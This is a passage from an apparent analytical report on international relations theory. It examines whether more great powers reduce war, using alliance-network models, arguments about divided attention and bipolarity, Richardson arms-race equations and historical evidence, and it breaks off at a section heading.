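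Actual alliances are less tidy than the theory predicts. Jackson and Nei note that the United States has alliances with both Israel and Saudi Arabia, and with both India and Pakistan. They also examined 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. None was fought between two fully allied groups of that size. That finding is weaker than it sounds, because a war of five countries against one could never have qualified. The Second World War also shows that most states can sort themselves into two blocs when the danger is great enough. Countries averaged about 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950, but only 1.7 if the count stops in 1940.

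### When survival is at stake

Many shared interests seem trivial beside national survival. In the four-state example, a threat to survival would outweigh all the other issues combined and push the states back into two camps, whatever their other ties. In 1913, for example, world exports were equal to 11.9 per cent of output, a higher share than in 1950, but the main trading nations of Europe still went to war in 1914.

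The best reply is that ties have most of their effect before a dispute threatens either side's survival. Few disputes begin as threats to survival. They become threats as each side arms, recruits allies and expects the worst of the other, and during that escalation a government that still needs its opponent for something has a reason to compromise. Gluckman's in-laws pressed for compensation after a single killing, before it turned into a war between communities. In Elbashï, by contrast, once the village had split into two factions, no lineage remained outside them to intervene.

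This reply doesn't help if the threat is large from the start, as it could be after one of the radical changes in weapons that the 1964 argument left out. It also assumes that the ties are worth protecting. Most writers who make this argument about states have trade in mind.

### What trade adds in the Jackson–Nei model

Jackson and Nei, two economists at Stanford, built a mathematical model of when alliances can keep the peace. Each country has some military strength. A country can attack another together with any of its own allies, and the victim's remaining allies defend it. The attack succeeds if

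attackers' strength > γ × defenders' strength,

where γ (gamma) is above 1 if defenders have the advantage. A country is vulnerable if some possible coalition could defeat it. Its own allies can join that coalition if they are also allied with the country leading the attack.

Alliances cost a little to maintain, so a country drops any that it does not need. Jackson and Nei call a network of alliances "war-stable" if it meets three conditions:

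1. No country is vulnerable.
2. No new alliance between two countries would make any country vulnerable.
3. Both partners need every existing alliance, because either would become vulnerable without it.

They prove that with three or more countries, no network containing any alliances can meet all three conditions. Imagine five equally strong countries in a ring, numbered 1 to 5, each allied with its two neighbours. If country 3 forms an alliance with country 5, it can lead 2, 4 and 5 against 1. Both of country 1's allies are now among the attackers, so it fights alone against four. It survives only if γ is at least 4. But a country that can hold off all the others does not need allies and will drop them. The ring therefore breaks the second condition if γ is below 4 and the third if it is 4 or more.

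The one exception is a world without alliances, which is stable if every country could hold off any two others together. The theorem applies to three countries or a hundred, so in this model adding powers never produces stability by itself. In the 1964 argument, changing coalitions restrain governments because an opponent may later become a partner, but in this model they are dangerous because a partner may later join an attack.

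Trade changes the result in two ways. Countries keep alliances that they do not strictly need for defence because those alliances also bring trade, and the extra allies deter attackers. An ally also has less to gain from joining an attack if conquest would destroy a valuable trading partner. Jackson and Nei show that stable networks then exist by proving two results for countries of equal strength that each do best with a certain number of partners, *d*.

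The first applies however great the spoils of war are. If no two countries share more than *k* allies, where *k* is less than *d* − 1, the network is stable as long as γ is at least (*d* + 1)/(*d* − *k* − 1). When each country has ten partners and any two share at most one, the threshold for the defenders' advantage is about 1.4. It rises to 2.75 when they can share up to five, because shared allies can turn on a victim together. This part of the model is closest to the idea of cross-cutting ties, since peace is easier to keep when a country's partners have different partners of their own.

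The second result requires trade to be valuable enough that losing one partner costs a country at least half of what conquering that partner would yield. Countries then never attack their own trading partners, and the defenders' advantage, γ, needs to be only (*d* + 1)/(*d* − 1), or about 1.2 with ten partners each. The network can have any shape, so two hostile camps with no ties between them could remain at peace under these conditions. This supports the view that trade prevents war, but gives little support to the claim that ties have to run between the camps.

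Jackson and Nei think the model fits the historical pattern. Between 1816 and 1950, an alliance had about a 70 per cent chance of still existing five years later. After 1950, the chance was 95 per cent. The average number of alliances per country rose from 2.5 to 10.5. After 1960, wars per pair of countries per year fell to less than a tenth of their earlier rate. That last figure exaggerates the decline, because the number of states in the data grew from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003. This raised the number of pairs from 253 to 18,336, and many of the new pairs were small states far apart that were never likely to fight. Wars per country fell by about two-thirds, which is still a large decline.

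In Jackson and Nei's regressions for 1950–2000, neighbouring countries that traded more were less likely to be at war with each other. For the outbreak of new wars, the result loses statistical significance once they allow for repeated observations of the same pair of countries. They also accept that democracy, wealth and technology changed over the same period, and that peace encourages trade. Other studies have had different results. Wayman cites an analysis of Correlates of War data that found no relationship between trade and war or military disputes from 1950 to 1976.

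Nuclear weapons are the main rival explanation for the decline in war. Jackson and Nei answer that these weapons alone cannot explain today's dense and lasting alliances, because their theorem holds for any distribution of military strength. But the theorem concerns alliances that countries value only for winning or avoiding wars. It shows that dense, lasting alliances need some other benefit to hold them together, and Jackson and Nei allow that this need not be trade. For many members of the Cold War alliances, that benefit could have been a shared ideology or American aid, neither of which would have given the two camps anything in common.

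## Divided attention and the danger of miscalculation

Premise 3 of the 1964 argument requires only that governments can handle a limited amount of foreign business at once and that each new power takes up some of that capacity. Even states with no friendship, trade or other common ground might then keep the peace, because none would have time to build up a quarrel with any other. Waltz objected that a government that watches a rival less closely is more likely to misjudge it.

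### The equal share and the minimum

If each of *n* actors divides its attention equally among the others, it gives each one a share of 1/(*n* − 1). Adding an actor reduces that share to 1/*n*, a fall of 1/[*n*(*n* − 1)].

| Actors | Others to watch | Equal share | Fall from the row above (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | – |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 50 |
| 4 | 3 | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 25% | 8.3 |
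| 6 | 5 | 20% | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 16.7% | 3.3 |
| 8 | 7 | 14.3% | 2.4 |
| 9 | 8 | 12.5% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 11.1% | 1.4 |

If a conflict needs at least a share *t* of a power's attention to escalate, equal shares are too small once the number of powers, *n*, is greater than 1 + 1/*t*. That means seven powers if the minimum is 20 per cent, and twelve if it is 10 per cent. The required number therefore depends heavily on *t*, which nobody can observe directly. The Correlates of War project never lists more than eight major powers at one time, so if the minimum were 10 per cent, there would never have been enough great powers in the last two centuries for the effect to reach them all.

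Deutsch and Singer meant only the share of attention available for conflict, since governments also deal with their rivals about visas, fisheries and trade. If half of a state's attention to a rival goes to such routine business, a 10 per cent minimum for conflict requires a 20 per cent share overall, and seven powers would be enough instead of twelve.

The formula also treats attention as fixed. Foreign ministries and intelligence agencies can hire more staff, but a president's time is limited. Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for decisions that only leaders can make, such as whether to answer a threat with a threat. Even then, leaders can shift their attention overnight. For thirteen days in October 1962, John F. Kennedy and his closest advisers gave most of their time to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Divided attention might stop a quarrel from becoming a crisis, but it can do little once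 the crisis has begun.

### Safer pairs, but more of them

Premise 3 is about relations between two states, but the conclusion is about war in the whole system. Adding powers also adds pairs of powers, so war becomes less likely overall only if the danger within each pair falls faster than the number of pairs rises.

Whether it does depends on how attention leads to war. Suppose the chance of war within a pair is proportional to the attention that one state gives the other. The total for the system is then proportional to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/(*n* − 1), which is *n*/2. More powers would mean more wars. But if a war needs both sides to be preoccupied with each other, its chance is proportional to the product of their two shares. The total is then *n*/[2(*n* − 1)], which falls as *n* rises. Setting the danger in a system of two powers at 1 gives these figures:

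| Actors | Pairs | Total danger if one side's attention is enough | Total danger if both sides' attention is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 45 | 5 | 0.56 |

The last column is a reasonable description of escalation, because an exchange of threats needs two participants. It is less suited to surprise attacks, which need only one. Even in that column, the total never falls below half its original level, however many powers join. The argument supports a larger reduction only if there is a minimum share of attention below which hostility doesn't grow at all.

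A single state fares better than the system as a whole because it belongs to only *n* − 1 of the pairs. If war needs the attention of both sides, the state's danger falls to 1/(*n* − 1) of its level with two powers, or a quarter with five. If one side's attention is enough, its danger stays the same no matter how many powers there are.

### When attention follows power

Governments watch some states more closely than others. The simplest way to model this is to assume that they divide their attention in proportion to each state's capability. Suppose there are six powers, two leaders with 15 units of capability each and four others with 5, 2, 2 and 1. Each leader's five rivals have 25 units in total, 15 of which belong to the other leader. Each leader therefore gives the other 60 per cent of its attention, three times the equal share of 20 per cent.

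| Rival's capability | Equal division | In proportion to capability | In proportion to capability squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |

The last column describes a government that worries about the strongest rival out of all proportion, perhaps because no other state could defeat it.

Adding minor powers hardly lowers the rival leader's 60 per cent share of attention. It would take thirteen more powers with 2 units each to bring that share below a minimum of 30 per cent. Two more powers with 15 units each would also be enough, reducing it to 15 out of 55, or 27 per cent. Alignment can raise it again. If the power with 5 units joins the rival leader's camp, that camp receives 80 per cent of attention. If it instead becomes an ally that needs no watching, the rival leader's share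 rises to 75 per cent.

Attention in this example isn't mutual either. The power with 1 unit gives each leader 38 per cent of its attention and gets 4 per cent back. The two powers with 2 units each give each other only about 5 per cent. New powers therefore distract the small states from their quarrels far more than they distract the leaders from each other, even though a war between the leaders would be the worst.

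A country's capability is only a rough guide to how much attention other countries give it, because old wars and disputed borders attract attention too. Pakistan's economy is about a tenth the size of India's, yet India's generals and diplomats give Pakistan more attention than they give many countries with larger economies.

### Waltz's case for two powers

Waltz made his case in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964) and again in chapter 8 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979). It has roughly these steps:

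1. Each of two superpowers knows which state threatens it.
2. A gain by either one anywhere in the world matters to the other, so neither can expect to expand unnoticed.
3. Each relies mainly on its own forces, which it can measure better than it can measure an ally's promises.
4. Among many powers, each is less sure who threatens whom, how strong the opposing coalition will be, and who will respond to an attack.
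5. Therefore two powers are less likely to stumble into a major war than many are.

Events in early 1947 fit the first half of this list well. Britain told the United States that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey, and within weeks President Truman asked Congress for money to take over. No other state could have replaced Britain, so the United States had no reason to wait for one to step in.

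The uncertainty that worried Waltz can grow quickly as the number of rivals increases. A government that judges any one rival's intentions correctly nine times in ten has only a 59 per cent chance of judging five rivals correctly at once, if its errors are independent. Coalitions are even harder to judge, because ten states can split into two sides in 511 ways. Military planners may have to prepare for each of these, although Deutsch and Singer see the variety as a benefit.

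Uncertainty about who will respond is a separate problem, which game theorists study as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose that each state that fears an aggressor, here called a guardian, gains 2 if the aggressor is stopped, and that any guardian that acts to stop it loses 1. A lone guardian acts because it gains more than it loses. With several guardians, each would prefer that another act. If they all follow the same strategy and cannot coordinate, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting, so the chance that none of the others acts must be one half. With two guardians, each stays out half the time, so both stay out a quarter of the time. The chance that nobody acts rises to 35 per cent with three guardians and 42 per cent with five. The first extra guardian raises this chance the most, just as the first extra power reduces attention the most.

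Waltz saw something like this in the 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped another state would take on the burden of stopping Germany. The game leaves out treaties and consultation, which exist partly to settle who will act. In the game, any one guardian is also strong enough to stop the aggressor, which was doubtful by 1939.

### July 1914 and October 1962

The National Interest's *America Is Navigating a Bipolar Era Amid a Growing Chinese Threat* illustrates Waltz's argument with two crises. European governments had many opportunities to misread one another's intentions in July 1914, whereas in October 1962 the two superpowers had to interpret only each other's intentions, and the prospect of nuclear war made the stakes clear.

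The contrast is less clear than it looks. Nobody had nuclear weapons in 1914, so the fear of them could explain the difference on its own. Europe had also largely divided into two alliances by then. The best evidence for Waltz in that crisis is Germany's hope that Britain would stay out, a mistake about a third party that could not have happened in a contest between only two states.

The American and Soviet governments seriously misjudged each other during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, expected to install the missiles before the Americans found out. American intelligence analysts estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were about 40,000, and did not know that the troops had short-range nuclear weapons. Both governments were paying close attention to each other, so the crisis shows that secrecy and wishful thinking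 can mislead a government even when it is studying its rival full time.

Uncertainty can also restrain a potential attacker. If a state would gain 5 from an unopposed attack and lose 10 if an outsider intervened, attacking is worthwhile on average only if the chance of intervention is below one third. A leader who puts that chance at one half will therefore hold back, while one who is certain that nobody will intervene will attack. Bueno de Mesquita argued in 1981 that the effect of uncertainty depends on how willing leaders are to take risks, so no single distribution of power always favours peace. Waltz's conclusion follows only if governments tend to be overconfident or enough of them are willing to gamble.

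### Too much attention

When two superpowers focus on each other, they can overreact. If each gain for one looks like a loss for the other, both treat minor events as tests of resolve and fear that ignoring one will invite the next. Waltz accepted this in 1979, naming miscalculation as the danger among many powers and overreaction as the danger between two. He considered overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it leads to spending on unneeded arms and possibly to some limited wars.

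That ranking reflects the superpowers' point of view. The Vietnam War was limited for the United States, but it killed well over a million Vietnamese. Deutsch and Singer drew a conclusion about how often wars occur as well as how large they are, so they could not dismiss such wars as tolerable.

The ranking also assumes that overreactions stay limited. On 27 October 1962, American warships enforcing the blockade of Cuba dropped signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. If its captain had used the torpedo, close watching would have produced the system-wide war that Waltz expected it to prevent. Nobody can say how likely that was, but the possibility makes a firm distinction between miscalculation and overreaction hard to defend.

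The Cold War is also the only long contest there has been between two nuclear superpowers, and it ended well for the United States, where most of this debate has taken place. According to the Stimson Center, America's victory has led many to assume that a new bipolar competition with China would offer the best prospects. The Cold War shows that such a contest can end without a great war, but a single case is little evidence of how likely that is.

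### Attacking a distracted state

A government that stops watching a neighbour may stop threatening it, but it may also fail to notice the neighbour's preparations for an attack. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey traced the outbreak of many wars to moments when a state seemed weak, for instance because of unrest at home or the death of its ruler. He thought wars begin when at least one side is optimistic about the result, and a rival's troubles are a good reason for optimism. Frederick II of Prussia invaded the Austrian province of Silesia in December 1740, less than two months after the emperor Charles VI died and left his lands to his inexperienced daughter, Maria Theresa.

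Having more great powers creates more chances to attack while others are distracted, because each state has more rivals that can draw its forces away. China began its large offensive against India on 20 October 1962, when Washington and Moscow were occupied with the Cuban missile crisis. The timing may have been partly luck, since Beijing had been preparing the offensive before the crisis became public. Still, neither superpower could easily give India its full attention that week.

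This objection differs from Waltz's, in which a distracted government makes a mistake. An opportunist may judge the situation perfectly. Better information would help prevent mistakes, but it might make opportunism worse by showing the attacker exactly when to attack.

But an attacker has neighbours of its own. Troops sent into one country cannot defend the border with another, and the victim may find allies later. Austria did, and by 1757 Prussia was fighting Austria, France and Russia together, in a war it barely survived. Opportunism therefore seems most dangerous when other powers are too few or too busy to punish it, as in the race for spoils that Motin expects when one of three great powers collapses. With five or six powers, more could intervene, though the volunteer's dilemma gives each a reason to leave intervention to the others.

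### Rosecrance's middle position

Richard Rosecrance (1966), in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future*, thought both sides described real dangers. Two powers that compete everywhere politicise every local dispute and go from crisis to crisis. Several powers are less preoccupied with one another, but they have more conflicting interests, and the outcomes of their quarrels are harder to predict. The extra pairs of powers that Deutsch and Singer counted as opportunities for cooperation are also opportunities for conflict. Rosecrance expected a world of many powers to have more conflicts, each less intense.

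He therefore favoured a mixture he called "bi-multipolarity". The two leading powers would keep conflicts elsewhere under control, and the other powers would mediate between the two leaders and act as buffers. He expected this to hold conflict in check but not to abolish it.

The six powers in the example above, two leaders with 15 units each and four smaller states, closely resemble the system Rosecrance had in mind. Each leader still gives the other 60 per cent of its attention. The smaller powers are too weak to calm that rivalry by distracting the leaders, so they would have to mediate or refuse support. The arrangement also requires the leaders to cooperate in restraining others while competing with each other. The smaller powers must be strong enough to act as a buffer between them without adding much to the uncertainty that worried Waltz.

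### Telling restraint from error

Michael Haas (1970) called the interaction-opportunity hypothesis one of the most elaborate of many *a priori* arguments in this dispute, meaning arguments based on reasoning rather than data. Counting wars would provide data, but it cannot test premise 3 separately. As powers multiply, distraction and cross-cutting ties could both reduce the number of wars, while misjudgement and the extra pairs of powers could both increase it.

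A better test would look at how much attention particular states gave each other before they fought:

- If distraction restrains states, wars should come mostly from pairs that had been preoccupied with each other for years, and disputes between states that paid each other little attention should usually fizzle out.
- If distraction causes error, governments should misread the states they watched least. Their cabinet papers should show that they expected no resistance, or expected some third power to stay out.
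- If distraction invites attack, the attacker should have been concentrating on its victim while the victim was looking elsewhere.

Researchers could estimate attention from the share of diplomatic cables, cabinet minutes or front-page stories that concern each foreign state. None of these measures is ideal, since newspapers reveal little about secret preparations and cables are full of routine business. A harder problem is that hostility itself attracts attention. Two governments close to war will think about each other constantly, so attention would look like a cause of war even if it were only a result of the hostility.

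Measuring attention several years before a war would help test these arguments. Studying cases where an unrelated event drew a government's attention away from a rival would be more useful. The attacks of September 2001, for example, drew Washington's attention away from China. If quarrels with the neglected rival become less intense, that supports Deutsch and Singer. More misread signals would support Waltz, and a rival pressing its claims harder would support Blainey. All of these could happen at once. A distracted government may start fewer quarrels but face more started by others, so the total number of wars could stay the same even if every mechanism was operating.

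## Arms races among more than two powers

Premise 4 of the 1964 argument is that arms races stop escalating once rivals give each other too little attention. Deutsch and Singer had in mind the kind of race Richardson described, so his equations can be used to check whether extra powers would slow one.

### Richardson's two equations

Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two hostile states, with military spending as the usual measure. Richardson assumed that they change as follows:

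d*x*/d*t* = *k*₁*y* − *a*₁*x* + *g*₁

d*y*/d*t* = *k*₂*x* − *a*₂*y* + *g*₂

The left-hand side is the speed at which a state's arms are growing. On the right are three terms:

- *k*₁*y* is the reaction to the rival. The more arms the rival has, the faster the state adds its own.
- −*a*₁*x* is restraint. Arms cost money and try the public's patience, so a state that already has many is slower to add more.
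- *g*₁ is grievance, the part that does not depend on anyone's arms, such as an old claim to territory. A negative value stands for goodwill.

Suppose both states are at rest and the first adds one unit of arms. The second comes to rest again only after adding *k*₂/*a*₂ units, the point at which its extra restraint balances its extra reaction. The first then wants another (*k*₁/*a*₁) × (*k*₂/*a*₂) units. If that product is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before and the race dies down. If it is above 1, each round is larger. The race is therefore stable when

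*a*₁*a*₂ > *k*₁*k*₂,

that is, when the product of the restraint coefficients exceeds the product of the reaction coefficients.

Because the condition uses products, a calm state can make up for a nervous one. If both states have a restraint of 1 and their reactions are 1.6 and 0.5, the product of the reactions is 0.8, which is less than the product of the restraints, so the race settles. Martins (2021), in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model*, notes that, except in extreme cases, either state could stabilise the pair whatever the other does.

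Grievances affect where a race settles, but not whether it is stable. If both states have restraint of 1, reaction of 0.5 and grievance of 10, each settles at 20 units of arms. With a reaction of 0.9 each settles at 100, so a stable race can still leave both sides heavily armed. With a reaction of 1.2 the race never settles, and arms eventually double about every three and a half units of time. If there is goodwill instead of grievance in this last case, so that *g* is −10, equally armed states that start above 50 units arm without limit, while those that start below 50 disarm.

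The equations describe how stocks of arms change, not whether war follows. Richardson said they show what people would do "if they did not stop to think", but a government that sees a race coming can negotiate.

Researchers have applied the two-state model to France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914, and to NATO against the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The pre-1914 case involves four great powers, but the model treats them as two actors because they had formed two camps. Europe was multipolar in power, but its arms race was close to bipolar in alignment.

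### Reacting fully to every rival

Richardson extended his equations to any number of nations. In the simplest version, *n* identical states are all hostile to one another, and each reacts to the arms of every other state as strongly as it would to a lone rival. If every state has *x* units of arms, each faces (*n* − 1)*x* units in foreign hands. Its own arms then grow at the rate (*n* − 1)*kx* − *ax* + *g*, and the race settles only if

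*a* > (*n* − 1)*k*.

Martins derives this condition and concludes that larger systems are harder to stabilise. With restraint of 1, reaction of 0.4 and grievance of 6, a race that is mild between two states runs away among four:

| States | Total reaction, (*n* − 1)*k* | Arms of each state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | Settle at 10 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Settle at 30 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Grow without limit |
| 5 | 1.6 | Grow faster |

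Adding a third state triples the arms of the original two, because each state now arms against two others and both respond to its buildup. This happens even though no government has become more hostile or less restrained.

Martins also considers states that differ from one another. He finds that no system of such states stays stable as the number of states grows without limit, and he sees this as partial support for Waltz's view that two powers are safer. But his proof assumes that reactions to additional states do not shrink towards zero as the number of states grows. Deutsch and Singer's argument from attention implies that they do, so the theorem does not refute it.

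Richardson's own figures for many nations are closer to full reaction. He estimated how strongly ten nations reacted to one another's arms in 1935, relying on the British radio and the *Glasgow Herald*, and admitted that the result was partly art and perhaps "caricature". His two coefficients for Germany and Czechoslovakia were 2 and 36, so he did not think states react equally. A computer simulation that starts from these estimates shows explosive growth in the arms of France, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union. That fits what happened next, but the simulation probably exaggerates the growth, because it lets each country react to many others at once and because Richardson seems to have set restraint too low.

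### Dividing the reaction

The conditions in the rest of this comparison, for divided attention and for partial hostility, are this report's own derivation from Richardson's equations, not a published result. They assume that the states are identical, that each has a fixed amount of attention and reacts to a rival in proportion to the attention it gives that rival, and that a state's arms threaten all its rivals equally.

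A state that divides its attention equally among *n* − 1 rivals reacts to each with strength *k*/(*n* − 1). It has *n* − 1 of them, so its total reaction is

(*n* − 1) × *k*/(*n* − 1) = *k*,

and the race is stable if *a* > *k*, whatever the number of states. Two states, five states and fifty states all have the same condition. Dividing attention cancels the harm that the added rivals would otherwise do, but it does no more than that. Two states with restraint of 1 and reaction of 1.2 are in a runaway race, and they would still be in one after three more states like them had joined.

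A state that reacts fully to each rival responds to the *total* of its rivals' arms, while one that divides its attention responds to their *average*. When every state is arming at the same pace, the average rises as fast as a single rival's arms would.

For the same reason, unequal attention doesn't matter in this model, though it was a serious problem for premise 3. A government that gives 60 per cent of its attention to one rival is responding to a weighted average of its rivals' arms, and if all the rivals have the same amount, every weighted average equals that amount.

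Deutsch and Singer are right about any pair taken alone. With three states, each reacts to each rival with a strength of only 0.6, and the arms levels of two states that reacted only to each other at that strength would stabilize. But the three pairs affect one another. When A buys arms because of B, C responds by buying more too, which alarms both A and B.

How much one pair's arms race affects the others depends on the weapons. A line of fortresses on one border doesn't threaten countries on the other borders, but a fleet can sail anywhere. If every weapon could be used against only one rival, each pair of powers would have a separate race, and adding a third power would be enough to stop the runaway race in the example. So the argument from divided attention works better for fortresses than for fleets or long-range missiles.

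Governments may not respond to an average. In 1889 Britain adopted the rule that its navy should be at least as strong as the next two largest combined, which is a response to a total. Many governments probably fall somewhere between responding to an average and responding to a total. If a state with four rivals reacts half as strongly to each as it would to a lone rival, its total reaction is twice what it would be with one rival, and adding powers makes the race worse. Adding powers eases the race only if the reaction to each rival falls faster than the number of rivals rises.

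### Fewer hostile pairs

So far every state has been hostile to every other. Suppose instead that each is hostile to a fraction *h* of the others and does not react at all to the arms of the rest. It then reacts with strength *k*/(*n* − 1) to *h*(*n* − 1) states, and the condition becomes

*a* > *kh*.

The table gives the total reaction when *k* is 1.2. With restraint of 1, the race settles if the figure is below 1.

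| States | Full reaction, all hostile | Divided attention, all hostile (*h* = 1) | Divided attention, three quarters hostile (*h* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | – |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | – |
| 9 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 17 | 19.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The break-even value of *h* is *a*/*k*, or about 0.83. Among nine states, *h* is 0.75 if each is hostile to six of the other eight, which is low enough to stop the race. Adding states has no effect as long as *h* stays the same. Six states could get below the break-even value with one friend each, or only three friendly pairs out of fifteen. Their total reaction would be 0.96, so the race would settle, but at twenty-five times the level of arms they would hold if they ignored one another.

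The gain depends on what governments do with the attention they no longer need to spend on a threat. The formula assumes that governments still give friends their share, perhaps because trade and diplomacy with them take time. If a government instead shifts all of that attention to its remaining enemies, its total reaction returns to *k* and the friendship does not slow the race.

For example, if four states form two camps of two, each has one friend and two enemies. If each state keeps a third of its attention on its friend, it reacts to each enemy with strength 0.4, for a total of 0.8, and the race settles. If it shifts that attention to its enemies, it reacts to each with strength 0.6, for a total of 1.2, and the race escalates without limit. An alliance against a common enemy seems quite likely to cause this shift, since its purpose is to let the allies concentrate on the enemy.

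Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, reached a more general result without assuming identical states. Following Richardson, he treated an alliance as reducing the reaction coefficients between allies to zero. A many-nation race is stable if and only if each state can be given a positive weight such that its restraint, multiplied by its weight, exceeds the weighted sum of the reactions its arms provoke in others. Setting some reactions to zero can only make this condition easier to satisfy. Forming an alliance therefore cannot destabilise a stable race and tends to lower the level at which everyone's arms settle. The same is true when a country becomes neutral.

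Šiljak acknowledged that states outside an alliance may react more strongly to its members once it forms, which his theorem does not cover. The four-state example shows that the allies' own behaviour could also undo the benefit. His result supports the idea that friendly relations slow arms races, but only if those relations don't increase hostility elsewhere.

These results also do not depend on whether ties are cross-cutting. Six states with two friends each could form two closed camps of three, or a ring in which each is friendly with its two neighbours. In both cases each state is hostile to three of the other five, so *h* is 0.6 and the total reaction is 0.72. The ring has many more possible go-betweens, but this does not affect the result because the equations depend on how many enemies a state has, not on how its friends get on with one another. Any advantage of the ring must come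 from the restraints described in the other half of the 1964 argument.

### Adding a minimum

Deutsch and Singer's own solution is a minimum share of attention, below which a state does not react to a rival at all. Suppose this minimum is the 30 per cent used as an example earlier. With four identical powers, every rival is still above the minimum, so each state's total reaction is 1.2 and the arms race escalates without limit. Adding a fifth power brings every rival below the minimum, so all reactions stop and each state's arms fall to the level that its grievances alone would produce.

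The effect is weaker, but still present, when powers divide their attention according to each other's strength. In the earlier example of two leaders and four smaller powers, each leader gives the other 60 per cent of its attention and nobody else more than 20. If powers reacted only to rivals that received at least 30 per cent of their attention, the leaders would ignore the smaller powers' arms and react to each other with a strength of 0.6 × 1.2, or 0.72. Their race would settle even though they remained each other's main concern. If *k* were 1.8 instead of 1.2, the reaction would be 1.08 and the race would continue.

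Richardson's equations contain no such minimum. They are linear, so half the attention produces half the reaction, and small reactions to many rivals still add up. Deutsch and Singer therefore have to add premise 4 to Richardson's model, and their argument depends mostly on it. In this model, extra powers slow a race if they reduce the fraction of states that are hostile to one another, or if there is a minimum and they push attention below it, but spreading attention more thinly does not change the race by itself.

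### Balance and chaos

Philip Schrodt linked Richardson's model of *n* nations to the balance of power in a 1978 article, and followed it in 1981 with a monograph on preserving distributions of arms in a multipolar world. The distribution matters because an arms race can settle and still leave one state dominant. Suppose three states each have a restraint of 1 and a reaction of 0.25 to each rival. If A's grievance, which can include its ambitions, is 48 and B and C each have a grievance of 3, A ends up with 60 units of arms and B and C with 24 each. This outcome is stable in Richardson's sense, but A has more arms than B and C combined, so Deutsch and Singer would not call the system stable.

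States can also be perfectly balanced while their arms grow without limit. Martins shows that identical states end up with equal budgets even if they start far apart, and even if the race between them never stops.

Saperstein (1991), in *The “Long Peace”*, tested the common belief that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided a major war because their world was bipolar. He was writing at a time when both were losing ground to the rest of the world. He used a nonlinear model, in which a state's response need not be proportional to what provokes it, with a coupling parameter that gradually turns a contest between two powers into one among three. As the system became more complex, the competition stayed stable under a narrower range of conditions. He concluded that the model lends credence to the belief that three powers are inherently less stable than two.

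Saperstein used "instability" to mean chaos, not unlimited growth. A system is chaotic if it follows exact rules but is impossible to predict in practice, because tiny differences at the start become large ones. A simple example is the rule that replaces a number *x* by 4*x*(1 − *x*). After eight steps, a starting value of 0.300 leads to about 0.45, while 0.301 leads to about 0.72. Saperstein's *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security* (1994) treats this unpredictability as a model of crisis instability and the possible outbreak of war.

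That is closer to Waltz's worry about miscalculation than to Richardson's arms races. A runaway Richardson race is predictable, since everyone can see arms rising year after year. In a chaotic race, arms may not trend upward, but no government can tell where the next move will lead. It is an assumption that this unpredictability leads to war, since uncertainty can also make a potential attacker more cautious.

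Saperstein's result is evidence against the claim that adding a third power must calm a rivalry. By the arithmetic of attention, that addition should help the most. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of a fourth or fifth power. It also fits Motin's view that three is an especially dangerous number of powers, but a mathematical model and a handful of ancient wars are not strong support. A smaller stable range doesn't necessarily make a stable outcome less likely. If the arrival of a third power also led the original two to react less to each other, the system could move into the stable range even as that range shrank.

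### Racing for a lead

All these models describe a build-up, in which states accumulate weapons and more weapons mean more expense. Even in a build-up, absolute numbers may be the wrong measure. Šiljak adopts William Caspary's criticism that security depends on the size of a state's forces relative to its opponent's, so if both sides double their arms, neither is safer or more threatened than before.

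Relative position matters even more in a race to be first with a new technology. A state in an arms build-up can decide that it has enough weapons, because a smaller force may still deter an attack. A state that expects the winner of a race to gain a decisive advantage has no comparable point at which to stop before the race ends. The main danger in a build-up is the size of the arsenals, but in a race to be first it can be haste, if developers skip tests that would delay them by a few months.

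Richardson's reaction term may also be a poor guide to behaviour. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that the German programme was far behind, but the United States carried on and used the bomb against Japan the following year. In Richardson's equations, a collapse in the rival's effort should have reduced the American one. By then, however, the project had other purposes, and the United States had already spent a great deal of money on it.

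A leader who cares only about staying ahead watches the closest rival and has little reason to respond to the total or average of all the others. If the leader is at 100, the runner-up at 95 and three more states at 40, removing those three would leave the pressure on the leader almost unchanged. A new competitor would start to add to the pressure when it came close to the front. Models built specifically for AI races address how the number of competitors affects the care each one takes.

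## What the historical record shows

Deutsch and Singer concluded in 1964 that war becomes less frequent and less intense as independent powers multiply. This is the part of their argument that statistics can test most directly, given a list of wars, a rule for counting powers and enough history for the count to change. In *The Steps to War*, a review of findings from the Correlates of War project, Vasquez (1987) credits the first test to Singer himself, who published it with Melvin Small in 1968.

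Later tests have mostly gone against the conclusion as Deutsch and Singer stated it. Having more actors has usually been associated with more wars or with no clear difference. Loose alignments have been associated with less war, but mainly in the twentieth century, and the studies differ so much in what they measure that even this result is uncertain.

### Systems with more actors

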